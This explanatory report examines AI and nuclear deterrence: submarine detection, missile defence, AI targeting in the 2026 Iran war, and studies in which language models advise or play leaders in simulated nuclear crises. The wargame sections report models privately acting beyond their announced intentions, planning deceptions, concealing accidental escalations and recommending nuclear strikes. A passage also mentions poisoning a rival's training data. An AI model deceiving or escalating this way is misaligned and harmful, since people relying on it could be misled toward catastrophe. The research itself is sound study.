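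They consider cyberattacks the greatest uncertainty on the second route. AI could find flaws in a rival's command network, but an attacker cannot test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a test on a copy is reliable only if the attacker knows the original well. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Pimpale sees more promise in cutting off communication with submarines. Only very low radio frequencies reach them under water, the land stations that transmit these are easy targets, and an attacker could jam the weaker signals that aircraft send. This could delay an order to retaliate, but British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the captain might eventually open it if no messages arrive from home.

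Missile defence threatens retaliation because it could intercept the weapons that survive a first strike. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would use all 44 on eleven warheads, with about a 63 per cent chance of stopping all eleven if the interceptors' failures were independent. Decoys would lower that chance. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

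Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable. The system needs so many because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles from one surviving submarine carrying 16, but not those from a large force that fired before the attack landed. Faster missiles would require many more interceptors, and interceptors would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

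Winter-Levy also describes a long dispute over whether a strike has to be perfect to be useful. Most academic theorists think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter anyone, but American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. In Ellsberg's terms, defences that save 18 of those 20 cities lower F, and so lower the threshold for striking first, even if the enemy can still retaliate.

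### What AI progress in 2026 changes

In June 2026 Pimpale pointed to AI discoveries in mathematics and physics as a sign that AI would soon automate engineering research too. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In his longer essay, he expected AI to complete software tasks several days long in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his timetable may be too slow for work done entirely on computers.

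Several obstacles to a disarming strike are partly problems of this kind, including separating a submarine from background noise, matching reports from different sensors, designing a cheaper interceptor and finding flaws in a rival's software. AI could make sudden progress on any of them. The most worrying case would be a navy that already had recordings of submarine sounds too faint for analysts to recognise. A better program might identify them overnight, without any new sensors. Winter-Levy warns that other states might not know this had happened.

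But if existing sensors never recorded a usable signal, a country would have to put more of them in the water or in orbit. Pimpale estimates that even with very capable AI, satellites would take at least a year or two, and a full system for finding submarines two to four years. He expects a planned American network of radar satellites to help, and its first satellite is due for launch in 2028. The forum essay notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, was three years. Rivals would see much of this construction and could respond.

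Testing a submarine detector may be the slowest part of developing it. A navy can test the detector on its own submarines, but they sound different from the enemy's. The navy can confirm that it has detected a rival's submarine only if it has another way of knowing where that submarine is. When a contact disappears, the submarine may have escaped or may never have been there. Even if each part of the system worked, the navy could not fully test the whole system before using it in an attack.

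The progress of 2026 therefore supports Pimpale's view of how quickly AI could design such a system, but does less to resolve the doubts of Winter-Levy and Lalwani about whether a leader could trust it. They accept that danger would grow if one state's AI improved faster than its rivals could adapt. The forum essay similarly argues that China will probably preserve its deterrent because it has its own AI industry, but that Russia, which has almost none, could eventually fall behind.

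### Fear of a future breakthrough

A cautious government would have to start building new submarines before it knew whether the threat to its old ones was real, because waiting for proof may leave it too late. Pimpale estimates that new submarines would take five to seven years to build even with advanced AI, longer than the two to four years he estimates for the system that would find the old ones.

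If a state fears that its submarines could be found, its quickest responses are also the most dangerous. It could adopt launch on warning, allow local commanders to fire, or keep more weapons ready, all in far less time than it takes to build a submarine. If launch on warning added a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mistaken launch, the added risk over ten years would be about 1 per cent, even if no one ever learned to find the submarines.

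Before the current AI boom, some Chinese strategists already worried that the United States might be able to destroy all of China's nuclear forces in a first strike, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). A LawAI commentary predicts that if artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most work) threatened deterrence, states would take serious risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

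Pimpale says a state that is falling behind could also attack its rival's AI by corrupting the training data, sabotaging training runs or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Such attacks would work only before the rival's lead became too large, so the state would have a reason to act early and on weak evidence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a related worry of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create openings for a preventive strike.

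A treaty could limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading state would sign one, since it would give up an advantage. But that state would also gain something, because a rival that trusts its submarines has less reason to put its other missiles on hair-trigger alert. Better software for analysing data that a navy already collects would be the hardest to limit, because satellites could not photograph it.

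## AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the plans for AI in nuclear strike planning

The United States has already used AI in a war to find, rank and assign targets on land, while software that could find submarines is mostly still to come. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. The war was conventional, but it is the best public evidence of what AI targeting software does for planners who have little time. Some American analysts want related tools to help with decisions about nuclear weapons.

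### From a yellow box to a strike

The software, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to sort through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the data company Palantir builds it, and in 2024 it drew on 179 data sources for Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East. Image-recognition software searches satellite and drone pictures and draws a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst can confirm or reject. When a user selects a target, Maven proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

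Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Maven also includes large language models, which go through intelligence reports and look for patterns in thousands of image detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Saltini and colleagues described much the same process for nuclear forces, called adaptive targeting.

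It is unclear which language model did this work in Iran. Most reports name Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and CSIS writes that Claude had powered Maven's language functions until then. But in June Stanley gave a federal court a sworn statement crediting a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Common Dreams quotes him as writing that Grok enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions within 96 hours. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the government submitted the statement to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit. The government therefore had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The Pentagon was also trying to replace Claude, because Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Both models may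 have been in use, but there is no public account of how much each contributed.

### More targets than weapons

American forces had struck more than 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

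It is harder to establish how much of this was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an old limit of 100 a day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was a little over double, American forces were already hitting more than 400 targets a day in 2003, without Maven.

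The tenfold figure probably measures how fast staff can process targets, while the comparison with 2003 measures strikes. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. That would take a staff from 100 targets a day to 5,000, the highest daily figure that Kane and Chaudhry cite from the book. American forces struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day in Iran, so a shortage of approved targets probably did not limit them. Stanley later said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

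In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Craig Jones, a scholar of military targeting, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI. However, much of the first day's target list was ready in advance. American planners had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and the Israeli military says that the United States and Israel spent thousands of hours on target lists before the war. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven did in Iran.

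Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford 2026) cites a report that a Maven user can approve up to 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. This leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. That may be enough if someone has already examined the site carefully, but it is too short for the user to discover that no one has examined it.

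The campaign did not produce the quick victory that seemed likely in its first days. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that AI targeting systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with success.

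### The school in Minab

In the first hours of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported at least 175.

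A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible for the strike, according to press reports in March. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had a play area by 2017. The site was still on the American target list, and one person familiar with the strike said it was listed as a factory. Each entry in the military's target database has an agency assigned to keep it up to date, but nobody had corrected this one. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Investigators found that the analyst's note had gone unnoticed and that the military's systems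 did not exchange data.

Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the school strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blames the people who built and reviewed the target list, and argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or by searching the internet. Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list that had lacked adequate human supervision. In October, Bloomberg reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times, that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI to be a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. The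 Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November.

These accounts can be reconciled. People probably created the outdated entry, and software may then have carried it onto the first day's target list, where nobody checked it properly. There is no public evidence that an algorithm misidentified the school as a military building from an image. The more serious charge is that fast software encouraged commanders to approve more targets than their staff could check. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Those warnings were built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If this is right, the software both sped up targeting and issued the warnings that officials ignored.

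Lawfare argues that the main problem is the military's process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI. But speeding up that process can multiply its mistakes. If one entry in 100 is out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets makes one mistake and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten, unless it also does ten times as much checking. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so developers do not build them.

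In a war with a nuclear-armed state, an outdated entry in a target database could also cause escalation. The database might still list a missile base as conventional after the enemy has moved nuclear missiles there. An attack on that base would look to the enemy like the start of a disarming strike, and the attacker would not know why the enemy was preparing to retaliate.

### Russian bombers on open runways

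Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 was a conventional strike on the nuclear-capable forces of a nuclear-armed state. The SBU, the Ukrainian security service that planned it, said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

AI had a small part in the operation. The SBU said that pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through mobile phone networks, and that software took over and followed a planned route when a drone lost its signal. Ukraine could find the bombers without AI because they were visible in commercial satellite images. The main difficulty was smuggling the drones into Russia, which took the SBU about a year and a half to prepare.

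Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on military sites if the attack would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia answered Ukraine's attack on its bombers with conventional missiles and drones. The loss of some bombers did not put its ability to retaliate in doubt, because it still had its silos, mobile launchers and submarines. Ukraine also had an obvious conventional motive, since the same types of bomber had been firing missiles at its cities. An attack that hit bombers, launchers and warning radars in the same hour would have been much harder for Moscow to interpret calmly, even if each part had a conventional purpose.

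### What US Strategic Command has disclosed

US Strategic Command says little about AI in nuclear targeting. Defense One reports that all US combatant commands, including Strategic Command, use Maven, but Strategic Command may use it only for its conventional strike and intelligence work. Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Their example of AI in nuclear operations is cybersecurity for the command network.

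Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, has said that AI lets his staff speed up their decision cycles and stay ahead of adversaries. His interview appears in Spanish in Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido*, and its concrete examples concern transport. General Randall Reed, whose command moves American forces around the world, said that AI gives Correll options for positioning those forces sooner.

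In August, Correll warned that AI might help adversaries choose targets faster, which would leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. Russian or Chinese officers could raise the same concern about his staff's faster decision cycles.

### A president with a few minutes

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms-control official at the State Department, argues on his website, New Paradigms Forum, for using AI to support a president's decisions about nuclear strikes. An American president warned of a nuclear attack today would have a few minutes to choose from a limited menu of strike plans that officers prepared in advance. If the president wanted to spare some targets and add others, the staff might not be able to work out a new plan in time. Ford says AI could draft one and estimate its military effect and the civilian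 deaths. He accepts that this might still be worse than hours of discussion with experienced advisers, but the president would not have hours.

This is a good argument if the attack is real and the president has already decided to retaliate. A president who can choose only between very large strikes may kill millions of people whom a more tailored plan would have spared. A limited reply could also leave the enemy a reason to stop. But adjusting a target list takes time away from checking whether the attack is real, and that checking was what mattered most in the false alarms of 1979 to 1983.

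The software could also be useful to a president who is not under attack. The New Republic, which fears that AI will make pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces easier, calls the intelligence behind the killing of Iran's leaders "frictionless". Friction in planning has some value, because a strike that takes weeks to prepare gives officials time to object, allies time to call and new intelligence time to arrive. If software produces a complete plan within minutes, with weapons assigned and casualties estimated, a president has to find a reason to reject it.

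Ford and the critics compare the software with different alternatives. For Ford, the alternative to a tailored strike is a larger one from the old list of options, so better options could reduce the harm. The critics have in mind crises in which the alternative is not to strike, where an option that looks clean and limited makes a first strike more likely. In Ellsberg's formula, such an option lowers F, the loss a leader expects from striking first, even if the software's estimate is wrong. The same program could have both effects. A government could limit it to planning retaliation, but a rival could not confirm this, and a list of the enemy's missiles is useful for both retaliation and a first strike.

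Nothing published shows that Maven influenced President Donald Trump's decision to attack Iran. The war is evidence that AI can speed up planning for a large strike, but it does not show whether faster planning makes leaders more willing to order one.

Ford is more worried about AI in conventional war than in nuclear command. A program that picks the most useful conventional targets will often pick command posts and communications, and some of these may also control nuclear forces. More than 2,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were command-and-control sites, according to White House figures that Klare cites. Striking similar targets in a war with China could cut Chinese leaders off from their nuclear missiles, even if no American intended it. Ford doubts that anyone can train software to be good at both winning battles and preventing escalation, because winning a battle is partly a mechanical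 problem, while preventing escalation depends on what frightened people on the other side believe.

### The objective decides the ranking

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, proposes using AI to estimate how China would react to different American strikes. The model would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims, the forces on both sides and what each side has at stake. If a president ordered a nuclear reply to a Chinese nuclear attack, it would estimate which option was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to provoke an all-out response. Commanders would treat the result as one input among others. Peters opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear use or the choice of targets.

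Which option the software recommends depends on what it is told to maximise, as an example with invented scores shows. Option A destroys targets worth 90 points and carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear escalation. Option B destroys targets worth 70 points and carries a 1 per cent risk. If escalation would be a loss of 1,000 points, the expected loss is 50 points for A and 10 for B. Software told to maximise damage alone would recommend A, but software told to subtract the expected loss from the damage would recommend B, which scores 60 to A's 40.

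| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to targets | 90 | 70 |
| Risk of nuclear escalation | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss from escalation | 50 | 10 |
| Score on damage alone | 90 | 70 |
| Score with escalation counted | 40 | 60 |

A program that counts only damage recommends A, and one that also counts escalation recommends B by 60 to 40, though neither has made an error. The systems Feldstein describes are closer to the first program, because they produce as many valuable targets as possible.

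The ranking also depends on counting escalation as a loss of 1,000. If it counted as a loss of only 400, A would win by 70 to 66, and at 500 the two options would tie. How many destroyed missile bases would be worth a given risk of nuclear war is a political judgement that no technical fact settles. If engineers enter that judgement as a setting, the president may never learn that somebody made it.

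Peters gives his own example, also with invented numbers. If the United States destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons, a model might predict a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. The last two add up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war. On the scale used above, that is an expected loss of 120 points, more than the total value of the targets in either option. A planner who saw only the most likely response, conventional attacks on American bases, might approve the strike.

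### A risk without a test range

Nobody can measure the risk of nuclear escalation the way engineers can test a missile's accuracy or analysts can count destroyed buildings in a photograph. Yet the result of the example depends heavily on that risk. With the loss set at 1,000, the two options tie if A's risk is 3 per cent instead of 5, and A is better if its risk is any lower. A president would therefore need to know whether the risk was nearer 2 per cent or 5.

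To show with 95 per cent confidence that a type of strike carries less than a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear response, a government would need about 60 comparable strikes that drew no such response. For a 1 per cent risk, it would need about 300. Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers is one case, which shows with the same confidence only that the risk was below 95 per cent. Five such attacks without a nuclear response would lower that limit to about 45 per cent. The cases would not be fully comparable either. Ford points out that two strikes with the same military effect can alarm an enemy to very different degrees, depending on when in a conflict they come.

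A language model can produce a percentage anyway, and a long explanation may make it sound well founded. That explanation would draw on history, doctrine and guesses about the characters of leaders who may not themselves know what they would do. Experiments with models as advisers in simulated crises can show how the models behave, but they cannot replace the missing record of real crises.

Peters anticipates this objection and argues that nuclear strategy always involves predicting an enemy's response, so it would be irresponsible not to use a model that did this better than people. Planners already make such guesses, often without writing them down, and a model might suggest a Chinese reaction they had overlooked. But nobody can yet show that a model predicts nuclear responses better than people do, since neither has a track record to compare. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that the Pentagon's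 strategy calls for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release, so a new model that gives different percentages could replace the old one before anyone had studied either.

Showing the president a range would be more honest. Instead of a score of 60 to 40, the screen could show that B is better if A's risk is above 3 per cent, and that advisers' estimates of that risk run from 1 to 10 per cent. This would leave the judgement with the president, but it would take longer to explain, and decision support appeals partly because it saves time.

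Ranking many options makes the problem worse. Suppose a program compares 100 strikes that would do equal damage and all carry a true risk of 5 per cent, but its risk estimates are wrong by up to four percentage points in either direction. It will rank first the strike whose risk it has underestimated most, and will probably put that risk close to 1 per cent. Comparing more strikes makes such a large error more likely, unless the program corrects for it.

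The risk also accumulates during a fast campaign. If each strike carried an independent 1 per cent risk of nuclear escalation, 20 strikes would carry a combined risk of about 18 per cent, although the officer approving each one would have considered only the 1 per cent risk of that strike.

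## Language models as advisers in simulated nuclear crises

There is no historical record of how often a given kind of strike leads to nuclear war, so researchers have put language models into simulated crises and counted their choices. The best-known result, nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, comes from an experiment in which models played heads of state. Hardly anyone proposes giving a model that role. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for a person, so the results do not transfer directly to a real crisis.

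### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several language models run invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

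Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, objects that such studies mostly used single decisions or simplified scoring, which gave players no reputation to build or lose. Newer models can play a crisis over dozens of turns, track an opponent's broken promises and plan deceptions. They differ a lot from one another, with no common shift toward calm or aggression, and the same model can behave very differently when the task changes.

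### Twenty-one games

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had the larger army.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They had 30 options, described only in words, ranging from surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Any nuclear action, even a verbal warning, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated it by one to three steps. Only the side that had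 the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher step, and in 76 per cent at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the steps above "limited nuclear use" are threats.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
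|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | None | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

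In about 650 choices, the models never took any of the eight options that conceded something, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to full surrender. Their mildest choice was to return to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Nuclear use made an opponent back down only 14 or 18 per cent of the time, depending on which of Payne's two counts one uses.

### Playing against a deadline

GPT-5.2 seemed restrained in games without a deadline, reaching limited nuclear use in 17 per cent of them and losing to every other model it played. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached limited nuclear use in every game and won most of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

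Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while in some of the games with deadlines the player's government or country faced destruction. Still, a model that passes a slow-paced safety test could behave differently when a leader has ten minutes to decide, so tests of models for use in attack warning should include the time limit.

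### Bluffs, accidents and first strikes

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced on almost three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini on half. Claude usually did what it had announced when the step was small, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious actions went beyond its announcement. In one game GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive. In another game Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only another threat.

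These forecasts are the part of the experiment most like strategic warning, since both involve judging what an opponent is about to do. On a hidden scale of up to 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average and Gemini overestimated them by 55. If two models with these leanings summarised the same evidence for a leader, the first would tend to lower p, the leader's estimate of the chance of attack, and the second to raise it.

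The briefing in one scenario stated that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Both sides got the same briefing, so each apparently read this about the other before either had acted. Playing against Gemini, Claude noted that another assessment rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable. It opened by returning to its starting positions and eventually won. Gemini also had grounds to doubt the report, but against GPT-5.2 it chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn because "the window for preemptive action is closing". A handful of games is too few to show how often either model would hold back.

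The accidents also bear on warning. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. (Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, describes these escalations as choices that exceeded the models' own reasoning, but the game's accident rule caused them.)

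### What the scoring rewarded

Payne's rules favoured the more violent side. On each turn, the player who chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear strikes reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote that territory was "the only victory metric". A threat against cities earned no more than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. A player could therefore win outright by striking hard before the other retaliated. The loss from striking first, Ellsberg's F, could be close to zero, which would make a first strike attractive to a human player too.

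*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with free-form moves and no set goals, in which two nuclear-armed countries clashed over a border. The models avoided war both before and after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

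Scoring can't explain all of the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns under Payne's rules without going beyond verbal nuclear warnings. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute escalation to the models' training texts, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. Nobody outside the companies that train the models can check either explanation.

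### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI asked models questions instead of having them play a game. Two international-relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each escalation question put a real nuclear-armed state in a crisis and offered five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, and nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of the questions five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

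Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 per cent of ERNIE's escalation answers, the lowest share of any model, and 23 per cent of GLM's, the highest. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the gap. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see that answer, but one who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An official who already wants to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommends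 it, and show the president only that answer. More consistent answers were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

Changing the country had a larger effect than adding pressure. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points, a statistically significant change for only three models. The differences between countries may be reasonable, since some states, such as Pakistan, threaten to use nuclear weapons early, or they may be stereotypes. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, which matters for anyone who wants a model to predict how a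 particular enemy would respond to a strike.

The questions have no correct answers, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers for comparison. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine existing options or attach conditions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of which models suit nuclear decision support.

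### One model in three tests

A third experiment shows how much a model's advice depends on the task. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when its country was certain to win without one.

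The same model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' test, but reached nuclear use in 17 per cent of Payne's open-ended games and all of his games with deadlines. Calling it cautious or aggressive based on only one of these tests would be misleading. Touchent's test combined a final round with a defenceless enemy, so striking had no drawback and there would be no later chance to strike.

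Some of the gap between the headline figures of 95 and 2 per cent arises because they compare a share of games with a share of choices. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 choices, counting both players. If players had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each choice, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. A 9 per cent chance would raise that to 95 per cent. Choices in a crisis depend on one another, so this calculation is rough, but 9 against 2 per cent is a fairer comparison than 95 against 2.

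Touchent also found that irrelevant wording could change the advice. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but these differences are too large to be chance.

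Because the opponent is defenceless, this experiment crudely models a perfect disarming strike, with F set to zero. Even so, in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched unless its country was losing. A president who asked two models about the same apparently safe strike could get opposite advice.

### Human players

People also use nuclear weapons in wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran crisis games with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some players had a cyber weapon that worked against the enemy's nuclear command, and many of them used it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that had the weapon launched a nuclear attack.

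Those figures suggest that critics of AI should not assume human players would never launch. The scenarios differed from those in the benchmark, so the figures do not show that people are more aggressive than the models tested there. The result also matters for the choice of strike options, because a weapon that seems able to stop the enemy from retaliating lowers F in the players' minds.

Games with human players also have weaknesses. League and Dawson point out that players vary in background and mood, and that games push them to act when a real leader might wait. Human players, like models, do not risk dying if the game goes badly. Researchers can repeat a game with models thousands of times, but Panda and Reddie argue that this produces data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

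### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. Handing the decision to a machine could make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain with two samples of the public (800 and about 1,060 people) and with 117 members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other a computer launches automatically if Russia's warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft.

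In the first public sample, automation raised the estimated chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. It also made people more opposed to crossing Putin's line, though the increase in opposition was not statistically significant in the other public sample. The members of Parliament put the chance of a Russian launch at around 39 per cent in both versions, but were 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line if a computer controlled the launch. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), describes the automated threats as more credible without mentioning that this did not hold for the members of Parliament.

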